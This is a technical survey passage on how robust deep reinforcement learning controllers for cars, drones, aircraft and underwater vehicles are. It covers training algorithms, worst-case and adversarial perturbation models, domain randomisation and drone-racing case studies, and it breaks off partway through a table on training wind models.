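# Robustness of deep reinforcement learning controllers for cars, drones, aircraft and underwater vehicles

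## Learned controllers and what it means for them to be robust

Deep reinforcement learning (DRL) trains a neural network by trial and error to choose the actions that earn the most reward over time. Engineers use it to build controllers for cars, drones, aircraft and underwater vehicles. Most of the training takes place in simulation, because an untrained network crashes many times before it drives or flies well, and a simulated crash does no damage. The trained network, called a policy, maps what the vehicle observes to a control action.

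A controller is robust, loosely speaking, if it keeps working when conditions differ from those its designers expected, such as when the wind picks up, the cargo shifts, a sensor drifts, or someone interferes on purpose. Researchers use "robust" for several properties, and a controller can have one without the others.

### How training works

Lee (2026), in *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics*, a set of university lecture notes, gives a small example: a mobile robot that has to dock at a station. The state is everything needed to predict what happens next, here the robot's distance p from the station and its velocity v. The action is an acceleration command a, within fixed limits. At each step the simulator moves the robot according to its velocity, changes the velocity according to the command, adds some random noise, and returns a reward:

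r = −(q₁p² + q₂v² + q₃a²)

The designer picks the three positive weights q. The reward is zero when the robot sits still at the station and exerts no effort, and negative otherwise.

A real vehicle's controller rarely has access to the vehicle's full state. It receives an observation from the sensors and estimators, which is often late and noisy. In *Adaptive Outer-Loop Control of Quadrotors via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for example, a four-rotor drone's observation consists of 22 numbers that describe its position error, orientation, velocity, rotation rates and previous action. The policy receives the last 32 observations together to compensate for sensor delay and other effects that a single observation cannot show.

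Training aims at the sum of rewards over time, with later rewards counting for less. Chi, Chen and Wei (2025), in *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, write the standard objective for a policy π as

J(π) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

where E is the average over all the random things that can happen and γ, the discount factor, lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.99, a reward 300 steps ahead carries about 5 per cent of its face value. At 50 commands a second, 300 steps is six seconds. Training of this kind puts almost no weight on a battery that will run flat in ten minutes, unless the designer builds that into the reward.

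The reward also only approximates what the designer wants. *A Heuristic Approach for Performance Tuning in RL-based Quadrotor Control* (2026) rewards a drone for bringing its velocity towards zero and penalizes it for large jumps between consecutive motor commands. Lee warns that a wrong sign, poor scaling or a forgotten failure condition can let a controller get high reward without succeeding at the task.

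### PPO and SAC

Most applied studies of vehicles train with one of two algorithms.

*Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced proximal policy optimisation (PPO). PPO runs the current policy to collect a batch of experience, then estimates how much better or worse each action turned out than the policy's usual result from that state. It makes the better actions more likely and the worse ones less likely. The update formula gives no credit for moving an action's probability further than a set fraction, such as 20 per cent, from its old value. After a few passes over the batch, PPO discards it and collects a new one. On seven simulated robot tasks, scored so that random behaviour earns 0 and the best result earns 1, PPO averaged 0.82 with the 20 per cent limit and −0.39 with no limit.

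Soft actor-critic (SAC), which Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues (2018) describe in *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications*, reuses past experience in training. A second network, the critic, estimates the future reward of each possible action, and the policy shifts towards actions with high estimates. SAC also adds a bonus for entropy, a measure of how random the policy's choices are, so that the policy keeps exploring during training and does not settle early on one behaviour.

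Lee recommends PPO when new experience is easy to collect, as in large parallel simulations, and a method such as SAC when trials on the robot are difficult to run. Neither algorithm makes the resulting policy safe. PPO limits how much each training update changes the policy, but it doesn't restrict the vehicle's actions.

### Where the policy sits in the vehicle

Vehicle control works in layers, and a policy can take over any of them.

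| Layer | What it decides | Usual classical method |
|---|---|---|
| Route | Which roads, waypoints or depths to pass through | Shortest-path search on a map |
| Speed and lane | When to brake, overtake or change lane | Hand-written rules, model predictive control |
| Attitude | How far to tilt, turn or pitch | PID, geometric control |
| Motors | Rotor speed, fin angle, steering torque | Fixed conversion formulas and fast motor loops |

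Engineers design classical controllers from equations. PID control bases its correction on the current error, the sum of past errors and the error's rate of change. Geometric control calculates which way a drone must point and how hard its rotors must push to produce the acceleration it needs. Model predictive control (MPC) uses a model of the vehicle to find the best short plan, carries out the first step, and then plans again.

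Drone studies place the learned policy at different layers of the control system. In *Reinforcement Learning with Inner-loop Dynamics Estimator for Aerial Manipulation under Uncertainty* (2026), the policy for a drone with a robot arm outputs an acceleration, a heading and rotation rates, which a geometric calculation and a conventional inner controller turn into torques. The policy in *Agile Fall Recovery for Quadrotors with Bidirectional Thrust via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) works one layer lower, setting total thrust and rotation rates, and a conventional controller sets the motor speeds. The learned controller in *Leveling the Playing Field* (2025), a comparison of classical and learned drone controllers, commands total thrust and torques. The policy in *A Heuristic Approach for Performance Tuning in RL-based Quadrotor Control* works at the lowest layer, setting each motor's speed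 directly to between 0.5 and 1.5 times the speed needed to hover.

The meaning of a robustness claim depends on what the policy outputs. A policy that only requests an acceleration has a conventional controller beneath it, which may absorb a gust before the policy has to react. The vehicle then survives the gust partly because of that controller. If the policy commands the motors directly, there is no controller beneath it to correct a bad output before it reaches the rotor.

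Learned and classical control also fail differently. MPC has to finish its calculation before each deadline, and a wrong model can lead to a plan that works in the model but not on the vehicle. A learned policy does its heavy computation during training and then runs quickly, but its behaviour depends on what the training contained. Lee recommends using MPC for as much of the task as it can handle and learning only for the rest. For example, the policy might adjust a few MPC settings or add a small, bounded correction to the MPC command.

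### Three objectives

The objective J(π) above assumes a single simulator. To train for a range of conditions, the designer must choose how to combine results from different conditions. Let ξ be the physical settings of a simulator, such as mass, wind speed and motor strength, and let J(π, ξ) be the expected discounted reward of policy π under those settings.

| Objective | Find the policy π that maximises | In words |
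|---|---|---|
| One simulator | J(π, ξ₀) | Do well under the best-guess settings ξ₀ |
| Average | E[J(π, ξ)], with ξ drawn from a distribution ρ | Do well on average over many simulators |
| Worst case | the minimum of J(π, ξ) over all ξ in a set Ξ | Do as well as possible in the least favourable simulator |

Domain randomisation, which means training in simulators whose physical parameters are redrawn at random, optimises the average. *Sim-to-Real Powertrain Vibration Control via Model-Based Assisted Domain-Randomized Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states the objective this way. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026) give the worst-case version in *RobustRLlib*, a software library and benchmark for robust training methods. The perturbation set Ξ is the stated range of changes within which the controller has to keep working.

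The following numbers are invented. They give the expected reward of two drone policies at three wind speeds.

| | Still air | 6 m/s | 12 m/s | Equal average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast policy | 100 | 90 | 20 | 70 | 20 |
| Cautious policy | 74 | 70 | 60 | 68 | 60 |

The fast policy does better in still air and, narrowly, on an equal average of the three winds, but the cautious policy has a much better worst case. The average depends on how the winds are weighted. If half of the simulated flights take place at 12 m/s and a quarter at each of the other speeds, the cautious policy leads 66 to 57.5. The worst case depends on the highest wind speed included. If that is 6 m/s, the fast policy wins 90 to 70. Someone has to choose these weights and limits before training starts, and the algorithm cannot check whether they match the conditions where the drone will fly.

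Some training methods compromise between average and worst-case performance. *What Transfers in Robot Learning?* (2026) describes EPOpt, which trains on the simulators in a collection where the controller performs worst, and another method that replaces the collection with a learned opponent pushing the robot off balance.

Training on a wider range of simulators covers larger errors in the model, but according to *Sim-to-Real Powertrain Vibration Control via Model-Based Assisted Domain-Randomized Reinforcement Learning* it also makes learning harder and may make the policy more conservative. Lee suggests measuring the important physics as accurately as is practical and randomising only what remains uncertain.

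Whether the price is worth paying seems to depend on how well the engineer knows the vehicle. Fujinami, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Randomization is Sample Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control*, analysed all three approaches on a textbook problem with linear dynamics, where the engineer first estimates the model from experiments. With plenty of data, trusting the estimate and averaging over a suitable spread around it both approach the ideal controller at the best possible rate. Their guarantee for worst-case design is weaker there. With little data worst-case design did better, since it can stabilise a system from a rough estimate. (They minimised the worst shortfall from the ideal controller, not the worst cost. In the invented table that rule also picks the cautious policy, whose largest shortfall from the better of the two is 26, against 40.)

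In the linear problem, a controller that fails to stabilise an appreciable share of the possible systems has an infinite average cost, so minimising the average rules it out. This does not carry over to most DRL, where rewards are normally bounded. If the reward at each step is between 0 and 1, a crash can reduce the discounted return by at most 1/(1−γ), which is 100 when γ = 0.99, and good flights on other systems can offset that loss in the average.

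Even the worst-case objective doesn't show how much performance varies from one flight to the next, because J is an average over random events. The fast policy's J of 20 at 12 m/s could mean slow, untidy flight every time, or one good flight in five and crashes in the other four.

### Four things called robustness

Tolerance of disturbances is the most familiar kind of robustness. Disturbances are natural influences, such as wind, currents, shifted loads and sensor noise, rather than deliberate attacks. Engineers can measure their strength and frequency and train the controller accordingly. Tolerance is limited by control authority, which is the force and torque the actuators can supply compared with what is needed to counter the disturbance. For example, training cannot enable a drone to hold its position when the wind pushes harder than its rotors can.

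Robustness can also mean resisting an adversary, a person or algorithm that picks changes to make the policy fail. *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) lists five points of attack: the environment, the observations, the rewards, the actions and the policy itself. Knowing how often disturbances occur naturally is little help in judging this kind of robustness. Random errors in a position signal partly cancel out over time, but an attacker can use errors of the same size to push the signal in the harmful direction at every step. An attacker can also seek out a combination of circumstances that ordinary weather would almost never produce.

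Researchers also call a policy robust when it transfers from simulation to hardware. The sim-to-real gap is the difference between a policy's behaviour in simulation and on the physical vehicle. Zero-shot transfer means running the policy on the real vehicle without further training. Randomising the simulated physics does not always close the gap. *What Transfers in Robot Learning?* cites a 2018 result on a four-legged robot, where transfer worked only after the researchers had improved their actuator model and then used randomisation to cover the remaining error. Delay is another common cause of the gap. Lee notes that many simulators pause while the policy computes a command, but a real vehicle keeps moving, so the command arrives too late for the state the sensors measured.

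A controller may also have to operate outside the range of conditions it was trained on. *Taming the Adversary* (2026) tests this directly. In one task, adversarial training (training the policy while an adversary perturbs it) used forces of up to 5 units, and the test included a force of 6. In another, training forces went up to 2.5, and the tests used 4 and 6. Outside its training range, a policy may degrade gradually or fail at once, and Lee states that randomised training gives no guarantee there.

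A controller's robustness in one sense is weak evidence that it is robust in the others. Chen and colleagues tested 20 algorithms under 220 kinds of change in simulated walking, manipulation, navigation and vehicle tasks. Methods built for robustness beat standard ones by an average of 10.3 points under the mildest changes and 5.1 under the most severe, on a scale where 0 and 100 are fixed reference results for each task. The kind of change a method was meant to handle did not reliably predict where it did best. One version of domain randomisation, designed for changes in physics, also scored highest when actions were delayed. A method trained against false observations also scored highest when actions were corrupted. When the researchers combined several changes, the two strongest algorithms they chose for the test fell below half their normal scores. Those combined tests used a hopping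 robot and a pushing arm, so the drop may be larger or smaller for an aircraft or a submersible.

### Surviving tests and being safe enough to certify

Suppose a team flies its drone 30 times in gusty weather without a crash, which is more evidence than many studies offer. If the true chance of a crash were 9 per cent per flight, the team would still see 30 clean flights about one time in 17. To support a claim of fewer than one crash in a million flights from test flights alone, at the usual 95 per cent confidence, the team would need roughly three million flights without a crash, all independent and representative of real use.

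Certification covers every condition within a vehicle's stated use, including those that no one tested. The applicant must state where and how the vehicle will operate, what counts as a failure and how rare failures must be, and then supply evidence that the vehicle meets this requirement across those conditions. A safety case is a structured argument that uses this evidence. It can include flight tests, but they are seldom enough by themselves to show that failures are as rare as required.

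Comparing controllers by task performance alone can miss important differences. Chen and colleagues trained a robot arm to open a drawer, and two of the policies performed equally well at the task. One kept the arm's joints within the agreed limits in 84 per cent of trials, while the other did so in none.

Evidence of robustness must also concern the same controller that will be deployed. During training, a policy usually picks its actions partly at random, and engineers often switch the randomness off for deployment. Lee notes that the two versions may behave differently. Evidence about the random version does not automatically apply to the deterministic one, to the same network after retraining, or to a vehicle with different motors.

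## Deciding what the controller must withstand

Before training a controller, designers have to write down its perturbation set, the list of changes it must withstand. Each entry should name the quantity that changes, how far and how fast it can change, how long the change can last, and whether it happens by chance or is caused by an attacker. "Robust to wind and sensor noise" is too vague to train or test against. Training, testing and proof all start from this set, so a fault missing from it can go unnoticed at every later stage.

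### Where trouble enters

| Entry point | By chance | On purpose | What to limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observations | GPS drift, radar noise, a frozen sensor | False satellite signals, altered camera images | Error in metres, degrees or m/s, and its duration |
| Actions | Worn actuator, delay, weak battery | Altered commands on the vehicle's data network | Change in force, steering angle or rotor speed |
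| Vehicle dynamics | Payload, wind, current, tyre grip | Hidden ballast | Mass, wind speed, friction |
| Surroundings | A car cuts in, a vessel drifts | A driver provokes hard braking | Positions and accelerations that are physically possible |
| Reward during training | A fault in the scoring code | Poisoned training data | Who can alter the data and code |

Errors in what the policy observes need a different mathematical model from changes in the vehicle or its surroundings. A GPS error of 5 metres makes the policy's input wrong but does not move the car. A heavier load or another car cutting in changes the real situation, which the policy may still observe perfectly.

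Wu and colleagues distinguish attacks during training from attacks during operation. Tampering with rewards happens during training and can produce a policy that pursues the wrong goal even with perfect sensors. Limits on errors during operation do not protect against this.

Some events fit more than one row. *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning via Optimal Adversary Aware Policy Optimization* (Nie, Fu and colleagues, 2025) treats control errors, outside disturbances and the sim-to-real gap all as changes to the action. A gust that pushes a drone sideways, for example, has much the same effect as a wrong thrust command. An engineer who enters gusts in both rows counts them twice and asks for more margin than the drone needs.

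### Uncertain dynamics

Researchers usually model control as a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of states, actions, rewards and transition probabilities P. P gives the probability of each next state, given only the current state and action. In a robust MDP, the engineer knows only that P lies in a set 𝒫. The goal is the worst-case objective from the previous section, with the minimum taken over all P in 𝒫.

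Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, shows how to build the set from data. The designer counts how often each action in each state led to each next state, then includes every P whose entries lie within a margin ε of those frequencies. The margin can be narrower where there are more observations. For a submersible with 100 logged runs in slack water and five in a strong current, the set would be narrow for slack water and wide for the current.

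In the usual reading, an opponent called Nature picks P before the run begins and doesn't change it. This favours policies with memory. In one of Grand-Clément's examples, only one of two actions leads to a reward, and the policy can't tell in advance which one (a thruster that may be wired backwards would pose the same problem). The best policy without memory tosses a coin every time, while one with memory can toss it once, observe the result and choose correctly from then on. At γ = 0.99, memory raises the worst-case return from about 24.9 to 49.3.

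Calculating the worst case over an uncertainty set of arbitrary shape can be NP-hard even for one fixed policy, so no known algorithm handles every large case in reasonable time. Many algorithms therefore assume that the set is rectangular. The strictest form of this assumption lets the opponent choose the worst probabilities for each state and action separately, as *Efficient Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes with s-Rectangular Ambiguity Sets* (2026) explains. There is then an optimal policy that needs neither memory nor randomness, according to *Dynamic Programming-Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2024).

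Such a set is convenient but less realistic, because it lets a drone's payload be heavy while it climbs and light while it descends. Schott, Gherbi and colleagues (2026) warn in *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* that these sets usually produce very hard attacks and overly cautious policies.

### False observations

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, define the state-adversarial MDP for cases where only the policy's observation of the state is wrong. When the true state is s, an adversary ν chooses a state ν(s) from a permitted set B(s) and shows it to the policy. The policy picks its action based on ν(s), but the vehicle's next state depends on that action and the true state s. For a car with a GPS error of up to 5 metres, B(s) contains every state that matches s except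 in position, which may be off by up to 5 metres.

An ordinary MDP with finitely many states and actions always has a policy that is best from every starting state. Zhang and colleagues prove that this can fail under an observation adversary, at least for policies that use only the current observation. Their counterexample has three states and two actions. Action 2 earns a reward of 1 in state 1, action 1 earns it in states 2 and 3, and the adversary may present any state as any other. These are the returns under the worst adversary, with γ = 0.99:

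| Policy | From state 1 | From state 2 | From state 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best policy without an adversary | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Coin toss every time | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Always action 1 | 0 | 100 | 100 |

The policy in the top row earns 100 from every state when its observations are true. Under attack it earns zero, because the adversary can always show it a state that calls for the wrong action. The coin toss ignores its observations, so false ones don't affect its score. Always taking action 1 scores higher than the coin toss from states 2 and 3 but lower from state 1. A policy can match its scores of 100 from states 2 and 3 only by never taking action 2, because otherwise the adversary could trigger that action in the wrong state. Therefore, no policy is best from all three states.

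In a small problem like this one, an engineer can still find the policy with the best average after fixing how often the vehicle starts in each state. Which policy is best depends on those frequencies, so they belong in the specification.

Zhang and colleagues also put a ceiling on the damage. Let D be the most that a permitted false observation can change the policy's action probabilities, on a scale from 0 (no change) to 1 (no overlap). The adversary can then lower the return by at most

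2[1 + γ/(1−γ)²] × R × D

where R is the size of the largest single-step reward. The ceiling is very loose. With γ = 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, the factor in front of D is 19,802, but the return can never exceed 100. The formula therefore guarantees something only when D is below about 0.005. It gives a reason to train policies that respond smoothly to their inputs, but little assurance about a particular vehicle.

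Smoothness does not remove every weakness either. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, solved a small grid maze exactly, without a neural network. An adversary that could shift the agent's apparent position by one cell still repeatedly drove it into a trap. A policy that used its past observations was robust to the same adversary.

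### Altered actions

*Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control* (Tessler, Efroni and Mannor, 2019) defines two models in which an adversary interferes with the policy's actions. In the probabilistic model, the adversary's action b replaces the policy's action a with probability α, which resembles a sudden push. In the noisy model, the vehicle always executes (1 − α)a + αb, which resembles a constant opposing force or a heavier vehicle. The probabilistic model always has an optimal deterministic policy, but the best policy in the noisy model may have to randomise.

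Both models need only the number α, but its physical meaning is not obvious. Suppose a drone's policy can set each rotor to between 0.5 and 1.5 times hover speed. In the noisy model with α = 0.1, a command of 1.5 can become 0.9 × 1.5 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 1.4. Because thrust grows with the square of rotor speed, maximum thrust then falls from 2.25 to 1.96 times the drone's weight. An engineer can compare that loss with what a weak battery or a chipped propeller would cause.

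Nie and colleagues use a more direct limit. Their adversary adds an error of at most ε to each component of the action.

### Why the worst adversary has to be learned

When the policy is fixed, the adversary can treat it as part of the vehicle. At each step, the adversary observes the true state s and picks a false observation from B(s), and the policy and vehicle together produce the next state and a reward r. If the adversary receives −r, it faces an ordinary MDP whose actions are false observations, and an optimal policy for that MDP is the most damaging adversary for the vehicle. Zhang and colleagues proved this equivalence in 2020, and Nie and colleagues state the same for altered actions.

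The adversary has to plan ahead. It might first nudge a car towards the edge of its lane without lowering the reward, then give a false reading of the road only when the car reaches a bend. A search for the most harmful error at each step would miss that sequence.

This problem is easier than the general robust MDP because the adversary chooses separately in each state, so the calculation splits into one choice per state. A real vehicle has far too many states to list, so the adversary learns by trial and error, as the policy did. In the 2021 experiments by Zhang and colleagues, the adversary needed only to run the policy, without access to its weights. A trained adversary may still be weaker than the worst possible one, so a car that survives it might crash against a better one.

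### Ways to limit an adversary

An adversary with no limits can make almost any task impossible. The most common limit is on the size of the error at each step, but researchers measure size differently. Zhang and colleagues let every component of the observation change by up to ε, while Schott and colleagues limit the length of the whole error vector. For a drone with 22 observed numbers, a limit of 0.3 per component allows an error of 0.3 in all 22 at once, whereas a limit of 0.3 on the vector's length allows an error of 0.3 in only one number, or 0.064 in each of the 22.

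The time an attacker can interfere also needs a limit. Some attackers interfere only at critical moments. *RoAd-RL* (2026), a benchmark for attacks and defences, also describes attacks that alter only a few observed quantities, and others that keep the error consistent from step to step, which makes them harder to detect. A limit on the share of steps can be misleading, because five per cent of a ten-minute flight is 30 seconds, and an adversary may interfere for all 30 seconds without a break.

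Attackers also differ in what they know. A white-box attacker has the network's weights, while a black-box attacker can only run the policy and observe what it does. Keeping the weights secret gives little protection if anyone can buy the same vehicle and practise on it. Test results also depend on how strong the attack is. Zhang and colleagues attacked a simulated two-legged walker that normally scored 4,620. An attack guided by a value estimate from the policy's own training reduced the score only to 4,589. With the same error limit, an attack that trained a new estimate reduced it to 914, so a team that tried only the first attack would have wrongly concluded that the walker was robust.

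Limits on an error vector often assume that an attacker has real-time access to the policy's inputs. In *Towards Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Environmental State Perturbation*, Wang and Liu (2025) instead model an attacker who can only rearrange objects before the run, into an arrangement that could arise in normal use. They tested this in a cooking game, where the attacker could make a limited number of changes, such as putting an onion or a dish on an empty counter, or onions in an empty pot. The attack still significantly reduced the rewards of standard agents. For a car controller, a similar limit might be the number of moved cones and badly parked vans.

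### When a natural range is the better specification

An adversary is the right model when someone can interfere with the signal, as with satellite navigation, which arrives by open radio. It is also useful when a rare combination of conditions would be disastrous and nobody knows how often it occurs.

Engineers can log wind, payload, currents and routine sensor noise, so a measured range with frequencies is usually a better specification for these than an error limit alone. Errors within the same limit can do far more harm when an adversary chooses them. On a simulated hopping robot, Zhang and colleagues found that random errors within the permitted limits lowered the average score by 8 per cent, from 3,168 to 2,915, while their strongest attack within the same limits lowered it by 77 per cent, to 734. A team that designs for the attack may give up speed or range unnecessarily if its vehicle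 will meet only the noise.

A natural range must still include how long errors last. GPS errors drift over minutes, and gusts last for seconds. If the simulator draws a new error at every step, most of the effect averages out and the test is too easy.

### From a bound to metres and seconds

Software usually rescales observations so that quantities in different units have similar sizes. A perturbation limit such as 0.03 therefore means little until someone converts it back to physical units. If a car's software divides distances by the sensor's 200 m range, a perturbation of 0.03 is 0.03 × 200 = 6 m, which is more than the length of a car. At 15 m/s (54 km/h), the car covers 6 m in 0.4 seconds.

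The same 0.03 can mean something quite different for other inputs. The scales here are invented:

| Observation | Software divides by | 0.03 corresponds to |
|---|---|---|
| Distance | 200 m | 6 m |
| Speed | 40 m/s | 1.2 m/s |
| Heading | 180° | 5.4° |

A car heading 5.4° off course at 15 m/s drifts sideways by 1.4 m every second and soon leaves its lane. It is safer to set each sensor's limit in physical units and convert it to a scaled value afterwards.

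The error's rate of change needs its own limit. If the policy acts ten times a second and only the error's size is limited, the distance error can go from +6 m to −6 m in a tenth of a second. The obstacle would then appear to move at 120 m/s, and a simple plausibility check would reject the reading.

### Sets that are too small or too large

Suppose the distance sensor freezes while the car approaches a stationary queue at 15 m/s. After 0.4 seconds the reading is 6 m too high, a scaled error of 0.03, which is the limit. After two seconds it is 30 m too high, a scaled error of 0.15. Passing every test within 0.03 therefore doesn't show that a controller can withstand this fault.

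Widening the set to 0.15 creates a different problem. Suppose the car can brake at 6 m/s², measures 30 m to an obstacle, and must always be able to stop before reaching it. If the true distance may be up to e metres shorter than the reading, the highest safe speed is √(2 × 6 × (30 − e)) m/s, ignoring reaction time.

| Bound | Possible error e | Highest safe speed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 m | 19.0 m/s |
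| 0.03 | 6 m | 17.0 m/s |
| 0.10 | 20 m | 11.0 m/s |
| 0.14 | 28 m | 4.9 m/s |
| 0.15 | 30 m | 0 m/s |

With an error limit of 0.15, the car has to stand still. If it has only that one reading, better training cannot help, because the obstacle may already be at the bumper. It is better to list the frozen sensor as a separate fault, with its own means of detection, and keep the tighter limit for ordinary errors.

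Schott and colleagues show the same effect in a grid world with one goal and several deadly cells. Given a large set, standard worst-case planning avoided the path to the goal. They also describe an agent that has to cross a narrow bridge. It can recover from strong interference on open ground, but the same interference makes the bridge impossible to cross. If there is another route, a robust policy should take it. If there isn't, the agent never succeeds during training and has nothing to learn from. Tessler and colleagues' probabilistic method did worse than ordinary training at balancing a pole, and they suggest too strong an adversary as one possible reason.

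When Schott and colleagues trained a simulated running robot against false observations of a single strength, it coped with errors of about that strength but not with much weaker or stronger ones. Training on strengths drawn evenly from a range protected it against a wider range of errors. The specification should therefore give the whole range of strengths, from zero to the maximum.

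## Training drones across varied physics and wind

Domain randomisation draws training conditions from the ranges in a perturbation set. Each simulated flight uses a slightly different drone, often in different wind, and a single network learns to control the drone across all these variations.

### How domain randomisation works

The engineer first measures the vehicle to find a sensible centre for each range of simulated values. For *MonoRace*, Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues (2026) built a simulator of a 966-gram racing drone with 30 adjustable parameters, covering thrust, drag, the turning effect of each motor and the time a motor takes to reach its commanded speed. They fitted most of the values to recordings of fast flights. The drone's weight is spread unevenly, with the battery at the front and the computer at the back. To measure how this affects its rotation, they removed the propellers,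 threw the drone spinning into the air and used the gyroscope readings.

The engineer then decides which parameters to vary and by how much. Bahnam and colleagues varied each one by a set percentage above and below its measured value. For most of their policies, they sampled each parameter separately, which produces some unrealistic drones, such as one whose four motors all differ in strength.

At the start of each training episode, the simulator randomly draws new values for the physics and wind and keeps them until the episode ends. The policy does not receive these values. A robust MDP also keeps the dynamics fixed during a run, but it uses the worst possible values instead of random ones.

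Training usually runs many copies of a simulator at once. *WAND* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2026) used 1,200 copies to train a drone to fly between obstacles in wind. Training for 400 million steps took about three hours on one graphics card.

Careful teams run the finished policy in a second simulator before the first real flight, because a policy can depend on quirks of the simulator it trained in. Tang and colleagues trained in Isaac Sim and tested in Gazebo. Both simulations used the same wind-force formulas, so the test could reveal dependence on one simulator's quirks but not errors in the formulas. The last step is to fly the real drone, normally by zero-shot transfer.

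### From Swift to MonoRace

Swift, the first autonomous drone to beat champion pilots, did not use domain randomisation. It won 15 of 25 races against three human champions (Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues, 2023, *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning*). Four of its ten losses followed a collision with a gate, and four followed a collision with the opponent.

Kaufmann and colleagues trained Swift's policy in an ordinary simulator and then used it to fly a real drone for about 50 seconds under motion capture, a system of fixed cameras that records a vehicle's true position. They compared the drone's own estimates of its position and velocity with the true values, and its real accelerations with the simulated ones. They added models of both errors to the simulator and continued training the policy in it.

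They also tested a policy trained with domain randomisation. In simulations with more realistic aerodynamics or noisy observations, it could not complete a lap, while Swift's policy could. The team acknowledges that this comparison was not entirely fair, because only Swift used flight data. With the same model of observation noise, the rival methods got further round the track but still did not finish reliably.

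The organisers of a race in Abu Dhabi in April 2025 banned motion capture and all other external aids, which ruled out Swift's method. Each drone had one camera and an inertial sensor, which measures acceleration and rotation. Bahnam and colleagues trained the winning system, MonoRace, with wide randomisation around the values they had measured.

Its policy is a small network with three layers of 64 neurons. It takes 24 inputs, including the drone's position relative to the next gate, its velocity and its motor speeds. The network runs on the drone's flight-control chip and sends commands to the four motors 500 times a second, with no conventional controller in between. Controlling the motors directly shortens the delay and avoids the unpredictable behaviour of conventional controllers when the motors are near their limits. One early policy switched the motors between minimum and maximum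 so violently that they overheated, and the team added a penalty for large jumps in the motor commands.

A race was two laps of a course with 11 square gates, whose openings were 1.5 m wide. MonoRace won the time trial against the other AI teams, a straight-line drag race, and a knockout tournament that included human champions. Its fastest run took 16.56 seconds, and it reached 28 m/s (about 100 km/h). Its semi-final opponent recorded 19.71 seconds in a later heat. The organisers' results list no times for the three humans in their heats against MonoRace, or for MonoRace in the final, so finishing times did not decide the final. In a race with four autonomous drones flying together, MonoRace came third after flying into a competitor that it could not detect.

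### Speed against reliability

The team trained several policies and named each after its best time. M16 set the fastest time, M17 won the time trial and M23 was the most reliable.

| | M16 | M17 | M23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variation in thrust at a given motor speed | ±15% | ±40% | ±50% |
| Variation in top motor speed | ±15% | ±33% | ±40% |
| Variation in most other parameters | ±45% | ±40% | ±50% |
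| Resulting maximum thrust, as a multiple of weight | 3.7 to 9.2 | 1.6 to 15 | 1.1 to 18 |
| Allowed distance from gate centre in training | 28 cm (23 cm at two gates) | 23 cm | 20 cm |

The thrust multiples follow from the first two rows, because thrust grows with the square of motor speed and the measured drone's maximum thrust is about 6.1 times its weight. Some of the simulated drones in M23's training could barely hover. Such a drone has little spare thrust for a late correction before a gate, which probably partly explains why the policy flies cautiously. The reward for the slower policies also stopped growing above a set speed.

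The training gates were much narrower than the real ones. In simulation, M23 had to pass within 20 cm of a gate's centre, while the real opening extends 75 cm to each side. The difference has to cover errors in the drone's estimated position and also the drone's width, because the simulator treats the drone as a single point.

M23 completed 38 of its 43 flights, or 88.4 per cent. Most of the failures came from hardware faults or development work. M17 completed five of seven. On M16's fastest lap, the drone stayed under control even though the measured forces and motor speeds at times differed from the model by more than 30 per cent. That is encouraging, but choosing the fastest lap excludes any lap on which something went badly wrong.

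### Why simulation predicted lap times but not crashes

Bahnam and colleagues flew each policy 100 times in simulation with every parameter varied by 30 per cent. The average simulated times were close to the real ones, but the simulated success rate was about 90 per cent for all the policies, fast or slow, so it did not show the trade-off between speed and reliability found on the real course.

Race time depends mainly on thrust, drag and the path through the gates, all of which the simulator models. Small errors partly cancel over two laps, but a crash can result from an error lasting only a second. In simulation, the policy received the drone's exact position and velocity. On the real drone, it received an estimate based on the camera and inertial sensor, and the simulator did not accurately model the errors in that estimate.

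Both of M17's crashes began when the drone's estimated position drifted from the true one. Hard turns and vibration had pushed the accelerometer past its limit of 16 times gravity, making its readings erratic. The team then changed the software to use the acceleration predicted by the drone model whenever it differed from the sensor's reading by more than 22 m/s². M17 completed two of four flights before this change and three of three after it.

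Interference from a cable also corrupted between 8 and 75 per cent of the camera images in ten recorded flights. The drone finished the course with half its images corrupted. On the flight with 75 per cent corrupted, it flew more than 25 m without a valid image, passed one gate and hit the next.

Randomising thrust and drag over wider ranges would not have revealed either fault. The accelerometer fault appears mainly in fast, hard manoeuvres, which may be why the simulated success rates hardly differed between fast and slow policies. Swift's error models address this problem directly, but they need motion capture to record the true position.

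### How realistic the training wind needs to be

MonoRace flew indoors, sheltered from wind. In *Statistical Turbulence and High-Fidelity Disturbance Fields for Quadrotor Flight Control*, Huang (2026) used simulation to test whether drones learn to handle wind better when the training wind is more realistic.

The simplest wind in the study is the 1-cosine gust, a smooth pulse taken from a US military specification for aircraft handling:

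w(s) = (w_max/2) × [1 − cos(2πs/d)], for s between 0 and d

Here d is the length of the gust, w_max is its peak speed, and s is the distance the drone has travelled into it. For a hovering drone, s is the length of gust that has blown past. A 20 m gust with a peak of 6 m/s adds 3 m/s after 5 m, 6 m/s after 10 m and nothing after 20 m. In a mean wind of 8 m/s, it passes a hovering drone in 2.5 seconds.

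Huang compared five levels of realism:

| Training wind | What the simulator does |
|---|---|
| None | Keeps the air still |
| Gusts | Sends 1-cosine pulses of varying strength and length |
| Turbulence | Adds random fluctuations with a standard mix of slow and fast changes |
| Vortices | Adds spinning vortices and moving gust fronts to the turbulence |
| Flow simulation | Replays wind from a large-eddy simulation, which solves the equations of air flow over a 200 m square of ground |

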